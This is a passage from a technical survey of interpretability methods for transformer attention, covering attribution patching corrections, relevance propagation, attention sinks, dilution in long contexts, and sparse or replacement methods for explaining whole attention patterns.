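Edin and colleagues keep the gradient but calculate it at a higher softmax temperature to counter attention self-repair, in which other positions with similar content make up for a lost one. The higher temperature flattens the weights and brings in positions with different content, so the gradient no longer vanishes. For a single attention weight, this is the same as evaluating integrated gradients at one point of its path, up to a constant factor. At a temperature of 2, T3 gets 0.68 times as much credit as T2 in the row of four, the same ratio as with the full path. The ordinary gradient gives a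 ratio of 0.42.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that local corrections like these don't address the main source of error in attribution patching, which they trace to how the rest of the network responds to a change. Their correction estimates the curvature of the whole computation after the patched component. For IOI in GPT-2, five small corrected steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 3.0%. The error was 3.3% for integrated gradients and 54.7% for Edin and colleagues' method. However, Edin and colleagues designed their method to rank connections between components, and it did well on a benchmark for that purpose. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of the comparison because it works on different units.

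Zhang and Wang's objection concerns effects on the model's output. When the target is an attention weight, no computation follows the softmax, so handling the softmax correctly removes the error they describe. This is a practical advantage of explaining a head's attention separately from how the model uses it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a number at the model's output, called the relevance, and passes it backwards, using fixed rules to divide it among the inputs of each operation. Two versions for transformers treat attention differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so the scores receive none, as in an attribution graph with frozen attention. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance to the weights and then back through the softmax to the scores.

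You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the softmax rule of AttnLRP. If $R(a_j)$ is the relevance that arrives at a weight, the score behind it receives

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_i R(a_i)\Big)$$

If all the relevance arrives at A's weight, so that $R(a_A)=a_A$ and the rest are zero, each score receives its value multiplied by the ordinary softmax derivative. A's score gets 0.688, but it gets 0.229 if we first subtract 2 from every score in the row, which leaves the weights unchanged. The credit assigned to each position is therefore as arbitrary here as it was for integrated gradients.

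The next rule divides a score's relevance among its terms in proportion to their size. This cancels the factor $s_j$, apart from a small constant that AttnLRP adds for numerical stability. T1, T2 and T3 receive credits of 0, 0.229 and 0.097, each split equally between the query and key sides. For a single weight, AttnLRP therefore gives terms the same credits as the ordinary gradient does and has the same saturation problem.

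You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes one input token at a time and measures the change in the prediction. When BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did. Treating the softmax weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in early ones. You et al. suggest that AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax causes part of its error.

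They also show that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, it assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the factors if the first two are multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are, even though setting any one factor to zero changes the result by 24.

This is evidence against sending relevance through a linearised softmax to find important input tokens. CP-LRP still doesn't explain attention, because it leaves out the scores. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because it misses tokens that can substitute for each other. Another test gave the opposite ranking. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) cumulatively removed tokens from 300 sentences given to GPT-2 Small and measured how well each method separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP scored 0.066 and CP-LRP scored 0.049.

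Chen and colleagues also found a case where an arbitrary constant ruined the result. GPT-2's raw output score for its predicted token is around −100, but this level is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every output score wouldn't change the prediction. When they used the raw score as the target, AttnLRP ranked tokens in a useful order on only 6% of examples. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary raised this to 99%.

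### Attention as a lookup

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, treats attention heads and MLPs as lookups that compare an input with a set of keys and add up the values the comparison selects. It keeps the softmax weights fixed as the model computed them and works backwards from the output. At each head, it divides the incoming credit among the key positions according to what each contributed to the output. It then splits each position's credit equally among the value, key and query.

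UNPACK divides the key and query thirds among earlier components by their share of that position's own score. This is a single-score decomposition, so it has the limits described earlier. In the row of four, T1 gets two thirds of the key and query credit that arrives through A, T2 gets one third, and T3 gets none.

UNPACK, however, uses the whole row to measure the strength of a connection between two components. It takes the standard deviation of what a component adds to the scores across key positions, because a constant shift doesn't change the softmax output. The strength is 0 for T1, 0.43 for T2 and 0.83 for T3. The value for T1 is correct, but the standard deviation measures how much a term changes the pattern in general, not whether it directs attention to A.

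Chen and colleagues tested these strengths by removing a component's output from the input of later attention layers and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between strength and this loss in performance was between 0.72 and 0.86. The backward credit also recovered known connections in the IOI circuit. Among heads above layer 0, the heads that steer name movers away from the repeated name typically ranked first on the name movers' query side.

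Layer-0 components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts with no repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a bias, and point out that a large contribution need not be a cause. Decomposing one score at a time may add to this credit, because a component that raises every score in a row equally still receives credit through the keys and queries, as T1 does.

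## Finding the competing positions that shaped the pattern

In the IOI task, name mover heads attend to "Mary" partly because of what other heads have written about "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped this circuit in GPT-2 Small, calls these other heads S-inhibition heads. They steer the name movers away from John. Their output carries information about both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. When the researchers swapped in output with this information inverted, the name movers attended to John and copied that name instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8.

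On an ordinary prompt, the weight on John is low because these heads reduce it, so an analyst who looks only at positions with high weights will miss the position where the heads act.

### Distractor keys in GPT-2 Small

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such effects in every head of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and tried to explain when its features are active, using features from an existing dictionary at the head's input. Two numbers matter for each input feature on the key side. Its coefficient with a query-side feature measures how much the pair raises the attention score, and its value score measures how much the output feature rises if the head copies from a token with that feature. The two numbers give three kinds of rule:

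- A skip-gram rule applies when a key feature attracts the query and has a positive value score. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule applies when a key feature attracts the query but has a low value score. "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- A counting rule arises when the first two compete, so that the output depends on how often each pattern occurs.

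One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses. Its main rule pairs "com" in the query with "://" in the key, but the feature is suppressed if "twitter" is also in the text. The coefficient of "twitter" with "com" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it hardly lowers the output directly. The output falls because the head copies less from "://". In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so replacing another site name of the same length with "twitter" changes the attention weight of "://" but not its attention score.

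Friedman and colleagues searched for such distractors by taking each output feature's best key feature and the query feature that matches it most strongly. They then checked whether any other key feature had a larger coefficient with that query and a negative value score. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. For the first layer, they also added one to four copies of the distractor token at the start of texts that contained the pattern. The more copies they added, the less active the feature became. Any added token would compete for attention and shift the positions of the others, so some of this drop may not be specific to the distractor.

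The paper gives three figures for how common distractors are:

- The abstract reports absence rules in over a fourth of features in the first layer.
- The introduction reports at least one distractor for over a third of skip-gram features, so it leaves out features that no skip-gram rule describes.
- The results section reports a distractor for the majority of skip-gram features. This figure seems to cover all layers, and absence rules become more common in later ones.

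All three figures include distractors that could matter, even if they rarely do. The search compares one key feature with a dictionary of 24,576, and a single stronger feature with a slightly negative value score is enough to count, even if the two rarely occur in the same text. But the search covered only the best pair for each output feature, so it may have missed distractors for other pairs. The share of texts, 5% to 25%, is a better guide to how often this competition occurs.

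Labelling a feature from its most active texts is almost certain to miss an absence rule. A text containing "twitter" has a low activation, so it never reaches the top of the list. The reader sees only other web addresses and concludes that the feature marks the end of any web address. Friedman and colleagues' test of skip-gram rules has a similar weakness, which they acknowledge. They tested the rules on the most active texts and on random inactive ones. Few random texts contain both a pattern and its distractor, so a rule that ignores distractors loses little accuracy. This weakness applies to their finding that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

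Counting rules show that a competitor can also help. For example, one first-layer feature is more active when the word "games" occurs several times. If the row of four had a second copy of A with the same score, A's own weight would fall from 0.644 to 0.392, but the two copies together would get 0.783, so the head would copy more of what A contains.

### The attention sink as a standing competitor

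Most rows contain an attention sink, a competitor that has little to do with the text. The sink is a position, often the first token, that takes up attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which the sink's key gives it a high score but its value vector is short. A head that attends to the sink therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

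A head can switch itself off by scoring the sink far above every other position. If the first token's score in the row of four rises from 2 to 6, its weight rises from 0.237 to 0.944 and A's falls from 0.644 to 0.047, even though A's score and its list of terms stay the same.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples from earlier research. A head in Llama 2-7B attends to various tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. If such a head attends to a word in one text and ignores the same word in another, the word's own score may be nearly the same in both.

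Removing a sink affects all the other weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment on models that kept only the most recent tokens in memory. When the first few tokens dropped out, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in memory fixed the problem. The row of four makes this plausible. With the first token's score at 6, deleting that token raises A's weight from 0.047 to 0.844, so a head that was almost off would copy from A at nearly full strength.

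### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proved that some tasks force a softmax head to use a sink. In the trigger task, each text has a fixed first token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

The main theorem concerns models with a single attention layer. For any small $\varepsilon$, if a softmax model's worst error on the task is low enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the model gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position other than the trigger.

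Ran-Milo's proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model regularly gives some ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Adding keys can only lower a softmax weight, so the problem reduces to short texts, where the token's value must be close to zero. This must hold for many tokens, including pairs that differ in only one part of their content. If we put a trigger after each token of such a pair, the two correct averages differ, but the model can't distinguish the tokens because both their values are close to zero. It therefore makes a large error on at least one of them.

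With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. This matches Ran-Milo's experiments on 16-token texts, where every head in a two-layer model formed a strong sink, but one head in a four-layer model gave the first token almost no attention.

ReLU attention solves the same task without a sink. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions, so the weights don't have to sum to 1:

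$$a_k = \frac{\max(0, s_k)}{n}$$

A head can then output zero by making all its scores negative. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer ReLU model can do the task perfectly with no attention on the first token, and trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks. The ReLU formula contains no competing scores, so a list of terms for one score would also explain the weight, apart from the number of positions. The need for a sink and the limit of single-score decomposition therefore both arise because softmax makes the weights share a fixed total.

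The task is artificial, and Ran-Milo leaves open which other tasks require a sink. The proof also covers only attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant. Models that have a learned bias in the denominator, such as gpt-oss, can avoid this condition, and so can models with a gate that shuts off a head's output.

### What gives the sink its high score

In GPT-2, much of the sink's score comes from a bias. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) split the score into terms and found that the product of the query bias and the key was unusually large at the first position. This term is the same for every query. They then changed parts of the model and measured the average attention weight on the first token, using 300 texts of 40 tokens and leaving out the first three layers and the last one.

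| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the strongest positional signal | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends almost entirely on position rather than on the word. Removing the query biases still leaves a weight of 0.251 on the first token, while an equal share would be only about 0.03 for the queries measured, so other terms must favour the first token too.

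Other models form sinks differently. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sink depends on the token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, moved the special token that marks the beginning of the text to position 8 (counting from 0), and a strong sink appeared there, with a weight of 0.92 in the head that attended to it most. When they put a random uncommon word at position 0 instead, no head gave that word an average weight above 0.05.

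The sink's high score can also come from the query token. On IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella found the control signals behind attention sinks on the key token in GPT-2 and on the query token in Gemma-2 2B. The GPT-2 result fits the explanation by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which the query bias picks up a signal carried by the first token. To explain why a head is off in Gemma, an analyst should first check what earlier components wrote at the query token.

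In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda found that the signals behind sinks lie in the directions that the model's vocabulary matrices use least. Interpreting these signals by the words they promote is therefore unlikely to reveal their role. Cancedda also found other tokens that draw attention from many positions and have large components in these directions, and suggested that they act as additional sinks.

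Attention to a sink can carry information. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which doesn't add a special first token, Ruscio and colleagues found a head that put nearly all its attention on position 0. That token's identity explained 91% of the variation in the main direction of the head's output. Because this head passes on information about which token came first, its attention to that token needs a separate explanation.

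### Dilution in long texts

Competitors can lower a weight by sheer number. Suppose A's score is higher than every other score by the same gap $g$ in a row of $n$ positions. Its weight is

$$a_A = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 5, A's weight is 0.60 in a row of 100 positions, 0.13 in a row of 1,000 and 0.015 in a row of 10,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the row's length to keep the weight constant.

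*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in practice. A model with ordinary full attention retrieved a single hidden item from a text of 16,000 tokens 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 32,000 tokens and 1% at 64,000. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length raised accuracy to 100% at all three lengths. On a harder version with several keys to choose from, the factor raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 4% to 97%.

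An analyst who finds a lower weight in a longer text needs to know whether the new positions are strong competitors or just numerous. The number $L$, the logarithm of the competitors' summed exponentials, separates the two:

$$L = \log(n-1) + \log\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq A}e^{s_j}\Big)$$

The first part depends only on the number of competitors, and the second on their average strength. *SharpDraft* (2026) similarly separates the effect of having more keys from changes in the contrast between the top keys and the rest, in a system where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. If only the first part of $L$ has grown, the text contains no particular distractor to find.

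### Position in the denominator

The number of competitors also depends on where the query is. Under a causal mask, the second token in a text can attend to two positions and the 101st to 101. Rotary embeddings are supposed to make attention depend only on the distance between tokens. But Ruscio and colleagues point out that even if every score is a function $f$ of distance alone, the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

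$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

and the denominator depends on $i$. Suppose a head gives the previous token a score of 3 and every other token 0. The previous token's weight is 0.95 for the second token in the text, 0.69 for the tenth and 0.17 for the 101st, although its score is always 3. If scores fall quickly enough with distance, the denominator levels off and the effect fades later in the text.

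Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in real models' scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains. They then removed the causal mask, so that every query had the same number of keys, and measured again. For the first five query positions, removing the mask eliminated 80% of the effect in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral-7B. The effect was about four times weaker in the next few positions.

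Ruscio and colleagues computed these percentages from scores, which a head computes before its denominator. Removing the mask can therefore change a score only by changing what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so the percentages don't directly measure how much the denominator changes the weights. The formula shows that position enters the weights through the denominator, but how much it matters there in these models remains unmeasured.

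### Heads with a predictable denominator

In some heads, the competitors matter as a group but hardly as individuals. Six of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that decay exponentially. For a fixed query token, each score in these heads is approximately a part that depends on the key's position plus a part that depends on its word. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the weight can be written as

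$$a_k = \frac{\pi_k f_k}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j}$$

where $f_k$ comes from the word and $\pi_k$ is the weight that position $k$ would have if all the words were the same. The denominator is now an average of $f$ over the row. If the words were independent, its variance would be $\sum_j \pi_j^2$ times the variance of $f$ for a single word. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, the standard deviation is about 14% of that for a single word.

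Replacing the softmax denominator with its typical value makes each word's contribution independent of the other words in the text. This approximation predicts fairly well which first-layer neurons respond to a context such as religious writing, but it is inaccurate at individual tokens. It also works poorly for about the first 50 tokens of a text, where the special first token has a large effect, and for heads that attend mostly to a few nearby tokens. One of the six heads gives more weight to keywords than to common words, so its denominator varies with the kind of text. For heads with more stable denominators, decomposing one score is nearly enough because the competition it leaves out is almost constant.

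### A search procedure

For other heads, the analyst has to find the competitors that matter. Suppose a term adds $c_j$ to the score of each position $j$. Removing the term from the whole row changes A's weight to

$$a'_A = \frac{a_A}{1+\sum_{j\neq A} a_j\,\big(e^{c_A-c_j}-1\big)}$$

Each competing position has its own entry in the sum, so the formula shows where a term has its effect. These are the entries for T3 in the row of four:

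| Position | Weight | T3 at A minus T3 here | Entry in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.237 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.087 | 1 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.032 | 2 | 0.205 |

The entries add up to 0.355, and 0.644 divided by 1.355 is 0.475, the weight that A has without T3. C has the lowest weight in the row but the largest entry.

A reasonable search starts by ranking the competing positions by weight, since the highest-ranked ones currently limit A's weight the most.

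The next step is to check the sink, which is often at the top of the ranking and may not be the first token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) also counts newlines and any other key that takes more than 5% of the attention as sinks, and treats attention to them as abstention. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the residual-stream vector at the first newline is hundreds of times as long as the typical one. If A's weight differs between two prompts, the analyst can check whether its ratio to the weights of other ordinary positions differs too. When the sink's score rose from 2 to 6 in the row of four, A's weight fell by a factor of almost 14, but it was still 7.4 times B's. If all the ordinary weights fall by the same factor, the sink is the likely cause, and its score is the one to decompose.

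The last step is to look for large negative terms at low-weight positions, which a ranking by weight puts at the bottom. A term that lowers a position's score by $m$ and leaves A's alone has an entry of $a_j(e^m-1)$. At a position with a weight of 0.001, the term must be about −7 for its entry to reach 1, the point at which removing the term would halve A's weight. Positions that resemble A, such as the other name in an IOI prompt, are good candidates.

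Calculating these entries for every feature pair takes a lot of compute, since even in the small Othello model a late row has nearly 60 million pairs. Adding up the pairs that share a query-side feature at each position leaves about 60,000 numbers for the same row, one per feature and position. The analyst can use these sums to find the important query-side features and positions, then split only those into pairs.

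This search can still miss redundant terms. Suppose that, instead of the −2 from T3, two separate terms each lower C's score by 4. A's weight is then 0.665. Removing either term lowers A's weight only to 0.662, because the other still keeps C's weight low, but removing both lowers it to 0.534. When a low-weight position has several large negative terms, the analyst should therefore remove them together as well as one at a time.

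## Explaining the whole pattern at once

ACC++ and the search for competitors both explain one attention weight at a time. But a head produces a row of weights for every token in every text, so explaining what it does in general requires a list of feature pairs that accounts for all those rows. One approach is to learn features that reconstruct the head's whole attention pattern. Another is to change or replace the attention layer so that there is less to explain.

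### Features trained to rebuild the pattern

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a project from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS) that trained features to rebuild the attention weights rather than the vectors or scores behind them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector, so its features cover everything that makes the vector vary, whether or not the attention layer responds to it. Rebuilding the scores would also capture much variation that doesn't affect the weights, since a position that scores far below the others gets a weight near zero, and still would if its score rose or fell by a few points.

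They began with two small networks for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One turns it into sparse query-side features and rebuilds the queries of all 12 heads from them, and the other does the same for the keys. The rebuilt queries and keys produce an attention pattern. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this pattern and the true one, while a penalty keeps most features inactive on any one token.

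KL divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another. For a row with true weights $a_j$ and rebuilt weights $\hat a_j$, its usual form is

$$D = \sum_j a_j \log\frac{a_j}{\hat a_j}$$

The divergence is zero if the two rows match and positive otherwise. Each position counts in proportion to its true weight. In the row of four, rebuilding A's score as 0 instead of 3 gives a divergence of 0.985, while rebuilding C's score 3 too low gives 0.065. The same error on a fifth position with a score of −10 gives about 0.000003. Squared error in the scores would treat all three mistakes as equal. An error on a low score still matters if the rebuilt score is far too high. For example, rebuilding −10 as 3 would give a divergence of 0.50.

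The choice of target also changes which terms look important:

| Term removed from the row | Fall in A's weight | KL divergence from the true row |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.244 | 0.121 |
| T3 | 0.169 | 0.152 |

T1 again drops out because softmax cancels it. T2 matters more than T3 for A's weight, but T3 matters more for the row as a whole because removing it changes how B and C compare with both the first token and A.

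Rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the networks could rebuild the right pattern from the wrong vectors. To prevent this, the researchers added two more KL terms, one using the rebuilt keys with the original queries and the other using the original keys with the rebuilt queries.

Each network had 2,400 features, which gives about 69 million coefficients for the 12 heads of a layer. To find out which features interact, the researchers then trained a mask that multiplies each coefficient by an adjustable number, starting at 1. A penalty pushes these numbers towards zero, while the KL divergence keeps the pattern accurate. Ranking the coefficients by size would be misleading, because two features with a large coefficient may always be weakly active, or may never occur together in the right order.

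They did this for layers 2, 6 and 10. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the coefficients and kept between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. Most of this reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the features had died in training:

| Layer | Live query features (of 2,400) | Live key features (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

With so few live features, about 98% to 99% of the coefficients involve a dead one, and the mask can remove those without affecting the result. It also removed 80% to 90% of the coefficients that involve only live features. The researchers suspect that attention layers really use few features, since the number of live ones hardly changed with dictionary size or learning rate. But they had not used the standard technique for reviving dead features.

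The reduction in active features is more useful. Each network used 14 to 20 features on a typical token, so a score has roughly 200 to 400 feature pairs even before masking, compared with about a million in the Othello model. With so few pairs, an analyst can decompose a whole row.

With the rebuilt patterns, GPT-2 recovered almost all of the performance it lost when the researchers set the patterns to zero. This is a fairly weak test, because zeroing the patterns harmed the model less than removing other components does.

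Some of the surviving pairs match what was known about the indirect object task. In layer 10, the same pair of features contributed most to two heads' attention to names, although one head copies names and the other suppresses copying. Other query features, including one that fires on titles, also paired with the key feature for names, and these pairs affected the heads to different degrees. The researchers suggest that these differences could explain why GPT-2 has several name movers that look redundant, since each may specialise in different contexts. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret.

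The mask also helped to explain a query feature that its top texts did not explain. It was one of the densest query features, some of which were active on a surprisingly large share of tokens. One of its strongest partners was a key feature that is active only on the token marking the beginning of the text. When the query feature is active, several heads attend more to that token, which in effect turns those heads off. The sink in GPT-2 therefore seems to depend partly on the query token, which fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that some of the sink survives without the query biases.

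A sparse mask can keep enough pairs to rebuild the pattern and still miss others that shape it. Suppose again that two separate terms each lower C's score by 4. Dropping one gives a KL divergence of only 0.004, while dropping both gives 0.218. With a strong enough penalty, the mask would keep one and discard the other, even though the model uses both.

This method keeps the coupling between scores and accounts for it during training. Its features describe the original model to the extent that the rebuilt pattern is accurate. It is less clear whether the method would work in a larger model, because the table of coefficients grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes.

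### Pairing features one to one

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a stricter design from Anthropic called QK diagonalization. It also learns query-side and key-side features, but each query feature interacts with only one key feature, so there is no table of pairs to prune. It adds up the scores from all the pairs and applies softmax, and training reduces the squared error between the result and the true attention weights.

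The simplest version, in which each feature is a single direction, did not work well. The researchers struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 with a reasonably small number of active features. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the explained pattern, however many features the researchers provided. When they trained on several heads together, the remaining features mostly cancelled each other out.

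The induction features were often easy to interpret, and they captured patterns more abstract than identical tokens. Some handled surnames, and others syllables in words starting with C or K. But Jermyn and colleagues suspect that it may not be possible to reproduce an attention pattern with a reasonable number of one-directional pairs, so they moved on to features with several dimensions. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

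They also tried predicting the attention weights directly, without a softmax. Each feature pair in that version depends only on the vectors at two positions, so it can't represent how a third position affects the weight unless one of those two vectors already contains the relevant information.

### Sparse factors of the weight matrices

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx FG$, instead of training a dictionary. Each column of $F$ and the matching row of $G$ form a unit that takes input from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. If we factorise a head's query and key matrices this way, each score becomes a sum over pairs of units, just as it was a sum over pairs of features.

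The method chooses the factors to reproduce the output of each matrix on a small sample of text. For queries and keys, this is the kind of target the MATS researchers avoided, because it also penalises errors that softmax would make irrelevant. A small error in the queries and keys doesn't guarantee a small error in the pattern, so the pattern needs to be checked separately.

Yan and colleagues demonstrate this check on head 3 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The average KL divergence between the original and rebuilt patterns was 0.0405, about a third of the divergence caused by losing T2 in the row of four. They then removed one query unit. The new pattern diverged from the intact reconstruction by 2.496, one attention weight changed by 0.775, and attention moved sharply towards the first token.

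The example shows that a single unit can control much of a pattern, but not how common such units are. Yan and colleagues found this unit by ranking unit pairs by their weights and trying the strongest ones on prompts. As in the Ivory Coast example, we can't tell from the result which scores were responsible, because a query unit affects the whole row. Comparing the unit's contributions at each position would identify them.

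Here too the softmax is unchanged, and the units describe the original model up to the approximation error. Replacing many matrices at once makes that error accumulate. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the model's loss on held-out text was 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44. But the fine-tuning trained the model to predict text better without requiring the heads to keep their original patterns, so an explanation of the fine-tuned model may not apply to the original.

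### Closing most connections

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the researchers retrain a model so that its heads copy from far fewer tokens. They multiply each attention weight by a gate $g_k$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$w_k = g_k\,a_k, \qquad P(g_k = 1) = \sigma(\sqrt d\, s_k)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\sqrt d\,s_k$ is the dot product before scaling. Training penalises the expected number of open gates. It strengthens the penalty while the model's loss is below a chosen limit, and weakens it when the loss exceeds the limit.

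Whether a gate opens depends on one score, so single-score decomposition can explain it. Shared terms also matter for this reason. If T1 were −0.5 instead of 2, the softmax weights in the row of four would not change, but the scores would be −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. In a head with $d = 64$, A's gate would open with 98% probability and the first token's with 2%, while B's and C's would almost never open. With T1 at 2, the first three gates would nearly always be open.

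The amount that passes through an open gate still depends on the whole row, because the softmax denominator includes the positions with closed gates. With T1 at −0.5, adding a hundred positions like C, all with closed gates, would still reduce A's weight to 0.153, the same as without gates. The coupling therefore shrinks, because competitors now affect only how strongly the head copies, not which tokens it copies from.

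This retraining left 0.22% of connections active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, and increased loss only slightly. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so an average head had at most one active connection for every seven query tokens. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 heads in the original model.

The researchers also trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attribution along an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero. An analyst has far fewer attention weights to explain, although each remaining weight still depends on every score in its row.

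Attention sinks shrank as well. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token fell sharply after the first three layers and was approximately zero from layer 5 onward. A gate can produce this result without lowering the first token's score. The token then no longer contributes to the output but still takes attention from other tokens through the softmax denominator, so an analyst should check the softmax weights both before and after gating.

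The simpler circuits belong to the sparse version of GPT-2, which is a different model from the original. When the researchers compared the most important heads in the two versions on two tasks, 40% to 50% were the same. For individual connections within a head, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers did not intend to preserve the original circuits, and regard reorganisation as an expected effect of the method. An explanation of the sparse model can suggest what to look for in the original, but it can't establish why an original head attended to a particular token.

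### Replacement attention layers

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and train a replacement for its attention layers. One reason is that the original heads may be poor units of explanation. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that each moved between tokens through a learned mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that many heads perform their functions jointly.

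The same team had tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one made of simpler heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not overcome difficulties in training them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* describes Lorsa, a related design trained on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, with 64 active per token. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction at the key positions and writes a single direction at the query position.

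A Lorsa head still computes scores and applies softmax to each row. For a query at position $i$, its activation is

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the single number that it reads at position $j$. The products $a_{ij}v_j$ show which tokens the activation came from, but not why the head attended to them. That requires explaining the weights, and they are as coupled as before. Groups of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia share their query and key matrices, so a layer has 96 attention patterns to explain where it previously had 12. In Llama the number rises from 32 to 256.

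The coupling is therefore now in the substitute, which also adds competition between heads. Only the Lorsa heads with the largest activations contribute to the output at each token. If a competing position draws attention away from A, the head's activation may fall below the cut-off, and it then contributes nothing.

The developers also wanted simpler scores, but accuracy fell significantly when they gave the heads shorter queries and keys. They suggest that the rule for where to attend may need several dimensions because, for example, an induction head has to match many different tokens. This is consistent with the difficulty Jermyn and colleagues had with single-direction pairs.

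Some Lorsa heads are more specific than the original attention heads. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". Its queries respond to the current token, such as "thank", and its keys respond to a "you" that followed the same token earlier. In the original model, two heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this behaviour. About 25% of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads, so explaining one original head would only partly explain that behaviour.

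Training compares only the outputs of the two layers, not their attention patterns, which limits what an analyst can learn about the original layer from a Lorsa head. In the example by Edin and colleagues, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. A substitute with weights of 1, 0 and 0 would produce the same output from a different pattern. Lorsa's developers found that its query and key matrices do not simply copy the original ones. A Lorsa pattern therefore shows how a layer could produce the output, and an analyst needs separate evidence that the original layer produces it the same way.

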